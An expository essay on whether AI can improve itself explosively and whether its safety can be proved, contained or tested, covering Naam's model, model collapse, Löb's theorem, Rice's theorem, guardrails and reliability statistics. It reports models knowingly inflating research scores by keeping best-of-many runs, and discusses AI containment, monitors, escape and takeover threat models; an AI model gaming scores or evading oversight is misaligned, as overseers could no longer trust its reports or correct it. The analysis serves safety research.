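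Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a mathematical paper, gives several reasons self-improving AI could be dangerous. Safety research and public debate would have less time to keep up, each new release would be a bigger jump, and a single AI with bad goals could corrupt all its successors.

Chollet's no-free-lunch argument doesn't rule out AI that improves itself. Three more specific arguments against self-improvement are that it gets harder as it goes on, that models get worse when they train on their own output, and that no system can prove its successor trustworthy.

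### Naam's calculation

Ramez Naam starts from chemistry, where even the fastest approximate methods for simulating molecules take about N² steps for a problem of size N. Suppose, by analogy, that designing a mind of ability N takes N² units of work. In the original version, which *Complexity no Bar to AI* quotes, Naam concludes that an AI twice as able as the whole team that built it could design a successor only 70% as able as itself. He doesn't show his steps, but these give his figure:

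1. Call the team's ability 1, so the AI's ability is 2.
2. A builder can do work in proportion to its ability, so the AI can do 2 units.
3. The best design it can finish has N² = 2, so N is about 1.41.
4. 1.41 is about 70% of 2.

By the same rule, a team of ability 1 could build only an AI of ability 1, so the AI of ability 2 could never have existed. Gwern also points out that an AI can always produce an equally able successor by copying itself.

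Naam has since updated the figures in *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*. They fit a rule in which building an AI of ability N takes N² units of work, and the work a builder can do is proportional to its ability. The team's own success sets the scale. A team of ability 1 built an AI of ability 2, which took 2² = 4 units of work, so a builder of ability 2 can do 8 units. Its successor has N² = 8, which makes N about 2.83, a gain of 41%. The next successor reaches 3.36, a gain of 19%. The gains keep shrinking, and ability never passes 4, double that of the first AI.

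### Where the ceiling comes from

The ceiling is very sensitive to the exponent. With ability measured in multiples of the original team's, the same rule gives:

| Work needed to design ability N | First AI | Its successor | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| N³ | 2 | 2.5 | 2.8 |
| N² | 2 | 2.8 | 4 |
| N^1.5 | 2 | 3.2 | 8 |
| N^1.1 | 2 | 3.8 | 2,048 |
| N | 2 | 4 | None |

Nobody has shown which row describes AI research. Naam borrowed his exponent from chemistry, so his result is a calculation from an assumption, not a theorem. Even the N² row ends with an AI four times as able as the entire team that built the first one, which would give overseers good reason to worry.

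The ceiling also depends on giving every generation the same time on the same hardware. Suppose the AI of ability 2 has unlimited time to design a successor of ability 4. The design takes 16 units of work and the AI can do 8 in the standard period, so it needs two periods. The next doubling takes four periods and the one after that takes eight. Ability grows steadily rather than explosively, but it has no ceiling. If the hardware doubles with each generation, ability eventually doubles each time too, even though the design problem is still quadratic. Naam acknowledged in a follow-up post that his graphs left out new hardware arriving over time.

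The comparison also depends on the choice of scale. If we square all the numbers in Naam's example, the same machines score 4, 8 and 11.3, and the ceiling is 16. The best possible machine is now four times as able as the first AI instead of twice, although the machines haven't changed. Naam's follow-up post defines intelligence as the ability to do AI research, so it is reasonable to assume that an AI with twice the score does twice the research. But we still wouldn't know how doubling the score would affect its ability to break into a power grid.

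Naam also cites Intel, which uses its chips to design better chips without causing runaway improvement. He notes that the doubling time of computing power has stayed roughly constant. But a constant doubling time means exponential growth, which his own N² model rules out. Intel wasn't working with fixed resources, but AI companies aren't either.

### Diminishing returns that still explode

Forethought's paper discusses a more careful model, which economists adapted from a theory of human research. Let A be the amount of useful work an AI gets out of each unit of computing power. If A doubles, a company can run twice as many AI researchers on the same machines. The speed at which A grows is then

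k · A^r, where r = 1 + λ − β

Here k is a constant, and λ measures how much adding researchers speeds up progress. It is 1 if twice as many researchers get twice as much done, and lower if they duplicate one another's work. The number β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find.

If β is greater than λ, growth is slower than exponential. If they are equal, growth is exponential. If β is less than λ, growth is explosive, and A reaches infinity in a finite time. With λ = 0.7, for example, growth is slower than exponential when β = 0.9 and explosive when β = 0.5. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, so the kind of growth depends not just on whether there are diminishing returns but on how strong they are, which has to be measured.

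Forethought treats the infinity as a sign that the model must stop fitting at some earlier point, not as a literal prediction. The paper shows that growth of this kind requires the time between generations to shrink rapidly toward zero. If each generation takes at least some minimum time, growth can be very fast but can't reach infinity in a finite time.

The need to test changes is one reason to expect a minimum time for each round of self-improvement. Hertling (2014), in *The singularity is still closer than it appears*, imagines an AI that needs 10,000 computers to run and has 1,000 ideas to test for improving itself. At 12 hours of training and testing per idea, one round takes 1.4 years, because there are no spare computers to run the tests side by side. So Hertling agrees with Naam that an overnight explosion is unlikely. But he also calculates that, if hardware kept improving at its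 historical pace, the same AI would need only 100 computers ten years later and one computer ten years after that. By then there could be a civilization of such AIs, even if none had become any smarter.

### Training on one's own output

A company could try to improve a model by training it on text the model generated. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues showed in *Nature* in 2024 that repeating this can ruin the model, with rare content disappearing from its output first. They called this effect model collapse.

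A list of 100 different bird names shows why. If you draw 100 names from it at random, allowing repeats, the second list will contain about 63 different names. A third list drawn the same way from the second will contain about 47, and a fourth drawn from the third about 37. A name missing from one list can't appear in any later list, so the number of different names never rises. After ten draws about 16 are left, and after 200 there is usually only one.

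Numbers drift in a similar way. Suppose the task is to estimate people's average height, and measuring 100 people gives an answer that is typically off by 1 cm. The first model invents 100 heights around its estimate, the second model averages those, and so on. How bad the hundredth estimate is depends on what happens to the real measurements:

| Data used in each round | Typical error after 100 rounds |
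|---|---|
| Only the last model's output | 10 cm |
| 10% new measurements, 90% the last model's output | 2.3 cm |
| Everything so far, real and invented | 1.3 cm |

In the first row, every round adds an independent error of 1 cm. Squared errors add up, so after 100 rounds the squared error is 100 and the typical error is 10 cm. In the last row, the data from round 2 make up half of the pool when they arrive, the data from round 3 a third, and so on, so the squared error is 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …, which never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64.

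In 2024, Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues proved the corresponding result for linear regression, a standard method of fitting a line to data, with the same factor of π²/6. In their experiments with language models, keeping the real data while adding generated data also prevented collapse. By round 100 of the height example, only 1% of the pool is real, so a shrinking share of real data doesn't cause collapse by itself.

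Keeping the data prevents decay but doesn't improve the estimates, and the hundredth is still slightly worse than the first. To get better, a model needs something besides more of its own output.

### Zenil's theorem

Zenil (2026), in *On the Limits of Self-Improving in LLMs*, makes model collapse into an argument against superintelligence. It runs roughly as follows:

1. An AI that really improves itself must become autonomous, so the share of fresh real data in its training must fall toward zero.
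2. As that share falls, the variety of the model's output shrinks, as it does with the bird names, and its picture of the world drifts, as it does with the heights.
3. Training on its own output can't add information about the world. This follows from the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory: processing a message can lose information about its source but never add any.
4. So self-training leads to decay instead of superintelligence.

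Gerstgrasser's result shows that a falling share of real data is not enough for step 2. Zenil's proof of drift covers a loop in which each model learns from the previous model's output and every round adds an error of the same size. If the pool of data grows instead, each later error has a smaller effect.

Step 1 is even less convincing, because it equates independence from people with isolation from the world. An AI that runs its own laboratory needs no human data but still gets new facts every day. Step 3 also doesn't show that ability can't grow, because a system can have all the information it needs and still lack ability. The rules of chess, for example, contain all the information needed to play perfectly, and AlphaZero improved through self-play by working out more of what they imply.

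The same applies to people. Someone locked in a room with only their own diaries would learn no new facts about the outside world, and their thinking might well grow stranger over the years, but they could still get better at mathematics.

In response to the example of AlphaZero, Zenil says that the rules of the game gave it a perfect judge. Open-ended subjects have no such judge. Another trained model used as the judge can decay too, and if the judge is a simple rule, the AI will learn to exploit it. He therefore exempts only systems whose results a formal, executable environment can check. That exemption is wide, because it includes proofs and much of programming.

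In a later revision of the paper, Zenil no longer claims that language models can't produce anything new. He asks instead whether a proposed design can pass a test whose result doesn't depend on what the model already believes. This seems like the right question, but many AI systems could pass such a test.

### What a checker changes

Suppose a model solves a certain kind of problem 10% of the time. It makes 1,000 attempts, of which 100 are right, and a checker decides which ones to keep for training the next model. If the checker never makes a mistake, the next model learns only from right answers, but few checkers are that good.

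A judge doesn't have to be perfect if its errors are random. The first of two flawed judges accepts a random 1% of the wrong answers, so it keeps 100 right answers and 9 wrong ones. A model that reproduces this mixture is right 92% of the time, and 99.9% of the time after another round.

Zenil's worry is justified for the second checker, which catches every wrong answer except those that use one particular trick. If 10 of the 1,000 attempts use the trick, the checker accepts those 10 along with the 100 right answers. The next model is right 91% of the time, but everything it produces passes the checker, so further rounds don't improve it. If the trick is easier than solving the problem, training may even push the model toward using it.

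How far self-training can go therefore depends on the kind of check. A proof checker has practically no such holes, although it doesn't assess whether a theorem is worth proving. Software tests miss errors that their writers didn't test for. An experiment is slower, but it can supply facts about the world that the model could never have worked out. None of these checks helps with a problem the model never solves, because there is no correct attempt to train on.

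AI research falls somewhere in the middle. A computer can check without human help whether a new training method raises a model's score, but scores are noisy and leave out much of what people care about.

### Löb's theorem

The third argument is about trust. Martin Löb proved in 1955 that if a formal system S proves "if S proves P, then P is true", then S already proves P. (As with Gödel's theorems, S has to contain enough arithmetic.) So a system can vouch for its own proof of a statement only when it can prove the statement anyway. The result follows quickly from Gödel's second theorem:

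1. Suppose S proves "if S proves P, then P is true".
2. Add to S the assumption that P is false, and call the new system S*. It follows in S* that S does not prove P.
3. If S does not prove P, then assuming that P is false doesn't contradict S. So S* proves that S* is consistent.
4. By Gödel's second theorem, only an inconsistent system can prove its own consistency. S* is therefore inconsistent, which means that S contradicts "P is false". So S proves P.

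Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff worked out in 2013 what this means for an AI that plans to replace itself. An agent that takes an action only after proving in S that the action is safe might consider building a more capable successor that follows the same rule. The agent can't check each of the successor's actions in advance, because the successor is meant to find actions the agent would never have thought of. So the agent needs a general argument that the successor will act only when S proves an action safe, that whatever S proves safe is safe, and that the successor will therefore be safe.

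Löb's theorem blocks the middle step. For every possible action, S would have to prove "if S proves this action is safe, then it is safe". By Löb's theorem, S would then prove that every action is safe, including harmful ones.

The agent could instead approve a successor that relies on a weaker system that S can prove sound. But that successor could approve only one with a still weaker system, so each generation could justify less than the one before. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff described partial ways around this and presented it as an open problem in the design of self-modifying AI.

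### Who needs the proof?

People improve their methods all the time without such proofs. Mathematicians adopted the axioms of set theory without proving them consistent, and surgeons switch to a new technique because it did well in trials. Companies hire successors to their chief executives on much weaker evidence. If human reasoning is a formal system of the relevant kind, Löb's theorem applies to it too and hasn't prevented these improvements.

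An AI could test its successor on a million tasks, find that it succeeds on 99.9% of them, and accept the remaining risk. Löb's theorem doesn't rule this out, because it limits what the AI can prove, not what it can learn from testing.

The obstacle therefore mainly affects an AI or developer that insists on a guarantee before every change, and has little to do with how fast an AI can improve itself. If one company waits for a proof that each new model is safe and its rival only runs tests, the theorem slows the first company but not its rival. This makes safe self-improvement harder and is perhaps a reason to worry more about fast self-improvement.

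A dangerous AI might improve itself more slowly if it can't prove that a successor would share its goals. An AI that cares about its goals has a reason to avoid building a successor with different ones, so without a proof it might prefer not to build any successor. But it might also take the chance, particularly if it expected people to replace it soon anyway.

### Measurements from 2026

None of the three arguments quantifies how much AI can contribute to AI research, but several groups have tried to measure it.

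OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures how much coding agents speed up the company's own research. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that the agents completed 46% of research tasks of two to four hours without human help. Success varied widely by type of task. The agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed at 75% of complex programming tasks for the software that runs finished models. Fortune (2026) reported in September that more than half of the successful tasks that took the agents four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention. People still chose what to work on and which results to pursue.

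The work that people still have to do limits the speedup. If agents did 46% of all research work instantly and nobody had to check it, research would go less than twice as fast, because the other 54% would take as long as before. If they did 90%, it would go ten times as fast, and at 99%, a hundred times. The speedup therefore depends heavily on the last few tasks that AI can't do, so a modest speedup now is weak evidence about the speedup later.

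The research group Epoch AI tested whether AI could carry out a whole project by giving two models 3,000 hours of computing on specialized chips and asking each to invent a training method (Owen and Bye 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). It compared the results with a method that people had recently invented and neither model had seen, in which an AI teaches itself from its past mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, or 35% on a generous reading that ignores how much Sol's method slowed training. Claude Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

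Both models also inflated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs and keeping the best scores. Their own notes show that they knew this was misleading, but it took human researchers to catch it. Keeping the best of several runs raises the score on any noisy test. If scores vary at random by about one point, the best of ten identical runs will average about 1.5 points above the true level. This is a practical example of the second kind of flawed checker, and an AI that trained its successors on such scores would be selecting for luck.

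Newer models did better, but they had probably seen the human method in their training data. GPT-6 Astra came closest by partly rebuilding it but still fell short of the original, so having the idea was evidently not the only difficulty. Owen and Bye conclude that AI is far from automating AI research, but add that progress has been exceptionally fast and that models from a year earlier would have done much worse.

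METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, studied how much human-directed AI helps research at Anthropic, which a test of one project can't show. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes METR's November report. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models had been improving about twice as fast as in the previous year and a half, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and AI's contribution to the research probably accounted for most of the change. METR saw no strong diminishing returns so far. This is evidence against a low ceiling like Naam's, at least at current levels of ability, but returns could still diminish later.

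Even this rate makes oversight harder, though it is far slower than an overnight explosion. During a three-month safety review, developers can now make as much progress as they used to make in six months.

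## Does undecidability mean that AI cannot be made safe?

No program can read the code of every possible AI and correctly report whether it will ever do harm. This follows from a theorem that the logician Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. In autumn 2026, news sites drew opposite conclusions from the theorem. InternetUA's *Межа суперінтелекту* (2026) used it, along with the halting problem, to argue that AI can never be all-powerful. A month later, another Ukrainian site's *Невозможность создания абсолютно безопасного ИИ доказана математически* claimed that absolutely safe AI had been mathematically proved impossible. The article attributes the proof to a study in *Transactions of the American Mathematical Society* but names no authors. The study is apparently Rice's own paper, which appeared in that journal.

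### What Rice proved

By Rice's theorem, if some programs have a certain behavior and others lack it, no single program can determine, for every program, whether it has that behavior. The theorem applies only to what programs do, so it doesn't rule out checking features of their text, such as whether a program has fewer than a hundred lines.

Strictly speaking, "behavior" here means which outputs a program gives for which inputs, and an AI could do harm on the way to its output. So it is better to prove the safety version directly. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge does this with two lines of code in CSER's *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021):

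1. Suppose a checker, H, always finishes and correctly reports whether a given program will ever do something unsafe, such as launching a missile.
2. To find out whether some program p halts on an input i, write a new program with two instructions. The first runs p on i, sealed off from the outside world. The second launches the missile.
3. If p halts, the new program goes on to launch the missile. If p runs forever, it never gets that far. The new program is therefore unsafe exactly when p halts.
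4. Show the new program to H, without running it. H's answer tells us whether p halts. This would work for every p and i, and Turing proved that no program can settle all such cases. So H does not exist.

Pérez-Acle points out that the limit is one-sided, which Rice's theorem alone doesn't show. If a program does something unsafe on some input, we can eventually find out by simulating it on more and more inputs for longer and longer. But no method can confirm the safety of every safe program.

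### A machine that can run anything

Alfonseca and colleagues apply the same two-line program to the containment of a superintelligence. They divide containment into two jobs: predicting whether the AI's program, R, will harm people when its input is D, the state of the world, and blocking R if it will. The first job is undecidable, so they conclude that containment is impossible.

The proof is about programs in general, but a superintelligence would be one particular program. To apply the proof to it, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that R can simulate any program and that D includes all the inputs such a simulation could have. They say this must be so because R and the world are arbitrarily complex. They also give R's language an explicit operation called HarmHumans(). The ability to simulate any program matters because a fixed machine with that ability can behave like any program it receives,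 so no algorithm can decide for every input whether the machine will harm humans. They add that formal verification, the practice of proving that software meets a specification, works only for restricted programs such as train schedulers, and that a machine meant to solve epidemics and poverty could not be restricted in this way.

CSER gives the counterexample of a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and stops, which is plainly safe. Rice's theorem rules out a method that judges all programs, but it doesn't rule out proving that a particular program is safe. Similarly, no procedure settles every mathematical statement, yet Pythagoras's theorem has a proof. As for the assumption that an AI runs arbitrary programs, builders could design one that doesn't, since the problems we want solved aren't arbitrary. A person with pencil and paper can also follow any program, and we don't conclude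 from this that people are unpredictable in principle.

We can answer Alfonseca and colleagues even if we grant the assumption. A web browser runs code from strangers without predicting what it will do. It protects the user's files by giving the code no way to delete them. Similarly, nobody can work out in advance, for every program, whether it will ever call HarmHumans(), but a monitor can block the call when the program makes it. Browsers do have security holes, but those are ordinary bugs, not consequences of Rice's theorem. The trouble with this answer is that harm in the real world seldom results from a single labeled instruction.

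Alfonseca and colleagues illustrate how hard prediction is in practice with the problem of finding which simple Turing machine with a given number of states, started on a blank tape, writes the most symbols before halting. No method solves this for every number of states. When they wrote, the answer for five states was unknown because about 40 machines seemed to run forever and nobody could prove it. In 2024 an online collaboration settled every remaining case and verified the result with a proof checker. The winner was the machine that had held the record since 1989, which halts after 47,176,870 steps. So the undecidability of the general problem had not made any of those 40 cases impossible to settle. But Alfonseca and colleagues also mention a six-state machine that halts after more than 10^36534 steps, which is too many for anyone to find out that it halts by running it.

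CSER acknowledges that its reply shows only that prediction is possible in principle, and that a particular AI may still be too complicated for anyone to predict in practice.

### Building from safe parts

If we can't determine whether every possible AI is safe, we could build only AIs whose safety we can prove. In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) propose starting from a few components that provably have a desired property and combining them only by operations that provably preserve it. Every system built this way has the property, and there are infinitely many of them.

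The main example is halting. Each layer of a neural network halts, so a stack of layers also halts, and a second program, the judge, can then check the output. If the judge rejects the output, the system instead gives a preset reply that the judge accepts. The judge therefore accepts the combined system's output on every input, however badly the network behaves.

An agent can undo this because it runs a model in a loop, with each output affecting the next input. The loop may never end, even though every pass does. The judge also sees only one output at a time. In an earlier version, *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024), Melo and colleagues suggest a counter that forces the agent into a final state after a feasible number of steps. They also suggest having few enough final states, perhaps 32, for specialists to examine each one.

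The weak point is that harmlessness, unlike halting, often isn't preserved when programs are combined. A program that reads your password is harmless if it tells nobody, and so is a program that emails a piece of text to a stranger, but running one after the other could send your password to the stranger. Melo and colleagues concede that the main practical difficulty is defining the judge, and that a guarantee of halting makes alignment decidable but doesn't make it easy to check. At 8 bits per character, there are more than 10^240 possible inputs of 100 characters, too many to test.

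### Systems that rewrite themselves

A proof about an AI system may no longer apply once the system changes. In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) grants that overseers could in principle check one fixed, finite system by exhaustive search. But he argues, against Melo and colleagues, that a general AI needs a guarantee covering every finite configuration it might turn into. Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 that no program can even list all the logical statements that hold in every finite structure.

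His main new result is about self-modification, which he represents as a rule that turns any program into its successor. If the rule makes at least one safe program unsafe and meets some technical conditions, then no algorithm can tell, for every program, whether the rule preserves that program's safety status. The proof applies Rice's theorem to this property. He concludes that even if we know a system is safe now, no algorithm can tell whether it will be safe after the next change, so only a narrow AI that has stopped changing can have a lasting safety certificate.

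This doesn't follow, and his own example of such a rule shows why. There, "safe" means that a program finishes on every input, and the rule makes every program run forever on all inputs except 0. If we know that a program is safe now, we know that the next change will make it unsafe. The only undecidable part is whether the program was already safe.

Other rules do cause the trouble Gumbau Mezquita has in mind. If an AI replaces itself with whatever program it finds in its inbox, we can infer little about its future safety from its safety today. But overseers could instead let the AI change only when a fixed checker outside its control has accepted a proof that the new version is safe, and the guarantee would then survive any number of changes. Gumbau Mezquita agrees that his theorem doesn't apply if the permitted changes are restricted in this way. He counts the restriction as a loss of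 generality, and it could rule out some useful improvements. Still, we usually consider people generally intelligent even though they can't rewrite their own brains at will.

### Guardrails and rival AIs

Companies put guardrails around chatbots, meaning rules and filters that block unacceptable requests. Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, claims to prove that some harmful prompts will get past any guardrails. Vassilev, who works at NIST, adapts a version of Gödel's theorem due to Gregory Chaitin:

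1. Pick a large number n, say ten million. Only finitely many programs are n bits long or shorter, but there are infinitely many unacceptable prompts, because one can always pad a prompt with harmless words. So for some unacceptable prompts, no program that short prints them.
2. Suppose the guardrail's checker could prove this about some particular prompt x.
3. Write a program that searches through all prompts and proofs until the checker accepts such a proof, and then prints x. This program needs only the checker, the number n and a few more lines, so it is much shorter than ten million bits.
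4. A short program has now printed x, which contradicts the proof. So a reliable checker never proves any truth of this kind.

The argument is sound, but it only shows that the checker can't prove a truth about how short a program can print the prompt. A guardrail has to determine whether the prompt is acceptable. A filter that blocks every prompt can't prove Chaitin's truths either, yet no prompt gets past it. Vassilev may well be right about real guardrails. He cites tests in which attacks on AI agents almost always succeeded, which is much better evidence than the theorem. His advice to keep searching for new attacks and updating the rules is sensible whether or not the theorem applies.

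Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues (2026), in *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution*, argue from Gödel's theorem and the halting problem that perfect alignment is unattainable. They propose living with misalignment by running AIs with deliberately different goals, so that no single one dominates. To test this, they held ten ethical debates among language models, totaling 1,029 comments. A human provocateur challenged a group of mostly commercial models, while two models instructed to be contrarian challenged a group of open ones. The open models changed their opinions far more often and covered more subjects.

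Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues interpret this as resilience, but they measured opinions, tone and subject matter, which don't show whether the group would have prevented any harm. A model that two contrarians can persuade might be a poor check on a dangerous one. The provocateurs also differed between the groups, so it is hard to tell how much of the difference in results came from the models. And if undecidability made a single AI uncontrollable, it would make a group uncontrollable too, because one computer can run all the members in turn as a single program. A better argument for diversity is that different checkers tend to miss different things.

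### The case that control is impossible

Some people believe that no one will ever be able to control advanced AI. Roman Yampolskiy's proof of this, which covers people as well as AI, is very short: order the AI to disobey. If it obeys the order, it is disobeying, and if it doesn't, it is disobeying too. So nothing can obey every conceivable order, but it is hard to see what danger follows from that. The rest of the case is more serious:

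- Nobody has shown that the control problem can be solved. Yampolskiy noted in 2021 that there was no proof of this, nor even a rigorous argument. Computer scientists normally find out whether a problem is solvable before spending years on it.
- CSER's reply assumes a particular program to prove things about. An AI that keeps learning will run on code that it derives from inputs nobody has seen yet.
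- Control is a loop: sense what is happening, predict its effects, compare them with what we want, and correct. Sensors miss things, small errors grow and corrections come late. An AI's activity would have far more effects on the world than any such loop could track.
- If machines could maintain and reproduce themselves without people, some would happen to change their surroundings in ways that helped machines spread. Machines can withstand temperatures and pressures that would kill us, and they don't need oxygen. Over a long enough time, conditions would drift outside the narrow range that humans need, whatever goals the machines had.
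- If people die out, there is no second attempt, so control has to keep working for as long as the machines exist.

The argument about learned code is the best answer to CSER, and it explains why a proof about an AI's original code is not enough. It has less force against a monitor that restricts what the code can do, because the monitor doesn't depend on what the AI has learned. The selection argument has the advantage of not assuming that any AI wants to harm anyone, but it requires variation that nobody corrects. A computer can catch the kind of copying errors that living things can't avoid, by comparing a copied file with the original and rejecting it if a single bit differs. Rival companies or rival AIs might introduce the variation on purpose, though. The argument also doesn't establish how fast the drift would be, and a drift that takes fifty years is a much more urgent problem than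 one that takes ten million.

The lack of a proof that AI can be controlled is a good reason for caution, but we would lack one whether or not control is possible. Nobody has found a law that rules out controlling AI the way a well-tested law of physics rules out perpetual motion, though people who think control is impossible often compare the two.

### Checking a proof that someone else found

*The verification gap* argues that an effective safety check has to be as complex as the system it oversees. Gumbau Mezquita similarly argues that only a general AI could judge another general AI, so each supervisor would need a supervisor of its own, without end. Both conclusions apply only when the overseer has to work out for itself whether the system is safe, not when it requires the AI to supply a proof.

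Checking is easier because it involves no search. To find two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,051, you will probably have to try quite a few, but you can check 83 and 97 with one multiplication. A proof checker only has to test each line of the proof against the axioms, the rules and the earlier lines, so it always finishes, and it can be a fairly small program.

A proof checker can verify a proof that no one understands. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) writes that his wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked for years toward a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. When she read OpenAI's proof, she found it "impossible to read it without AI help". As far as Aaronson could tell, no human had yet understood the proof, but the proof checker Lean had accepted it.

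An overseer could therefore refuse to run any program without a valid proof of safety. Rice's theorem allows this, but it implies that the overseer will reject some safe programs because they have no proof in the chosen system. Other safe programs will have proofs too long to find or check. The limit mainly affects overseers, human or machine, who lose the use of some harmless systems. It becomes dangerous if they run unproved systems anyway, perhaps because a competitor does. An AI faces the same limit when it judges unfamiliar programs, such as a rival's code, but most harmful plans don't require that.

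In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues proved that seL4, the core of an operating system, does exactly what its specification describes. seL4 has about 8,700 lines of C code, and the proof was about 200,000 lines long and took some 20 person-years. Two years later the team proved that a program running on seL4 can't alter data it has no permission to change. This bears directly on the assumption of Alfonseca and colleagues, because an operating system will run any program you give it, and the team didn't have to predict what those programs would do.

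Most software has no such proof because proving even this little code took twenty person-years. AI may be changing that. The Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis is about 85 times as long as the seL4 proof, though the two are in different languages and line counts are a crude measure. In *Riemann is Good News For Alignment*, Snider (2026) considers it lucky that AI became superhuman at research before it could act with broad autonomy in the real world. One good use of that time would be to have AI write proofs for the software that will have to contain its successors.

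### What the proof would have to be about

Klein and colleagues assumed that the processor works as its manual describes. In 2018 researchers disclosed Meltdown and Spectre, hardware flaws that let a program on many common processors read data it was not permitted to read. No proof about the code alone could have ruled them out.

An AI that acts in the physical world needs many more assumptions of this kind. Opening a valve may be harmless or deadly, depending on what is in the pipe and who is standing next to it. No programming language has a HarmHumans() instruction that a monitor could look for, so someone has to describe in formal terms which actions lead to which injuries. Any proof is then about that description, and it is worth only as much as the description is accurate. (Agreeing on what counts as harm is a separate difficulty.)

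The other obstacle is the network itself. The designers of seL4 wrote it so that they could prove things about it, whereas training produces billions of numbers that nobody chose. Proofs are possible for small networks. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues studied a prototype collision-avoidance system for drones, whose networks each had 300 artificial neurons. They proved, for example, that a network never reports "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. Each neuron is either on or off, and for any fixed pattern of on and off the network reduces to a simple formula. But 300 neurons allow up to 2^300 patterns, and Katz and colleagues showed that the general problem is NP-hard. A large language model has far more neurons, and the conditions to check are harder to define. "Another aircraft is straight ahead" can be written as a formula, but nobody can write one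 that picks out all the requests for help with a weapon.

Developers can avoid analyzing the network by proving something about a small program that checks the network's outputs before they take effect. Suppose a network sets the doses for an insulin pump, and a verified program blocks anything above two units an hour. Provided the pump works, the patient will never get more than that, no matter what the network has learned. The patient could still die from too little insulin. To prevent that, the small program would need blood sugar readings, and the proof would then depend on a sensor.

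## How much safety can testing establish?

Developers can test a system even when nobody can prove that it is safe. The maker of an insulin pump could run it through thousands of simulated days and count the dangerous doses. If there were none, the pump might still fail tomorrow, but the maker would have some evidence that failures are rare and could use statistics to estimate how rare.

### The 3/n bound

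Let p be the probability that a system fails in any one trial, and suppose it gets through n trials without failing.

1. The chance of passing one trial is 1 − p, so the chance of passing n independent trials is (1 − p)^n.
2. To find the failure rate at which a clean record would be only 5% likely, set (1 − p)^n = 0.05.
3. Take natural logarithms of both sides: n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p.
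4. So p is about 3/n.

A system with a failure rate above 3/n would have less than a 5% chance of passing n independent tests without a failure. When a system does pass them all, statisticians therefore put its failure rate below 3/n "with 95% confidence". The probability that the system is this safe may not be 95%, because it also depends on how safe such systems usually are.

| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed, all without failure | Time at one trial per second | Failures at this rate in a billion uses |
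|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 50 minutes | 1,000,000 |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 35 days | 1,000 |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 95 years | 1 |

Raising the confidence level takes relatively few extra trials. At 99.5% confidence the bound is 5.3/n, which matches the limit of 5.3 in a million that *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) gives for language models with no failures in a million trials. Developers can also run many tests at once, so 3 million trials of a language model are practical. But people query language models billions of times a day, as Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. At that volume, a model that had passed 3 million trials could still fail thousands of times a day.

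### A billion hours without failure

Aircraft engineers faced this problem decades ago. The usual requirement for civil airliners was less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) cite a calculation that makes this requirement look reasonable. At that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, counting only one of the many critical systems on board. The requirement formally excluded software faults, but Littlewood and Strigini see no good reason to exempt software when engineers quantify the other risks.

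By the 3/n bound, a single copy would have to run for 3 billion hours without failing, or about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini get a similar answer by another route. They imagine an observer who starts with no idea how reliable the software is. After T hours without a failure, this observer should put the chance of getting through another t hours at

T / (T + t)

A thousand clean hours therefore justify even odds on a thousand more, but only about a 0.1% chance of lasting a million more.

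The developers' past record adds only limited assurance. If a team's methods have produced ultra-reliable software in all ten of its projects, the same kind of calculation gives an 11 in 12 chance that the next project will succeed too. Repairs can introduce new faults, so engineers who fix something late in testing need another long run without failures before they can trust the result.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli of NASA considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Seeing it fail once would take an average of 1.14 million years of testing with one copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies.

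Butler and Finelli found an exception for systems that act rarely but run quickly. If a system handled one input a month and each test took a tenth of a second, 16 days of testing would be enough. This could help with an AI that makes only occasional decisions, but they warn that systems that act rarely usually need longer to process each input, and that someone still has to check the answers.

### How engineers certify software anyway

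According to Littlewood and Strigini, the aviation guidelines of the time set no numerical limit on software errors because no available method could confirm that a program met one. The guidelines called for good engineering practice and thorough documentation instead. Littlewood and Strigini summarized this approach as requiring a very low failure probability and then using "some other, insufficient method of certification".

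British nuclear guidance did not let a plant's designers assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands. Designers can check a claim of that size by running about 30,000 trials without a failure. Designers who needed more safety had to add a separate mechanism. If a mechanical shutdown had the same failure rate and failed independently of the software, the chance of both failing would be one in 100 million.

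Other industries have not solved this problem either. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronics, recommends statistical testing but states that ultra-high reliability is hard to demonstrate that way.

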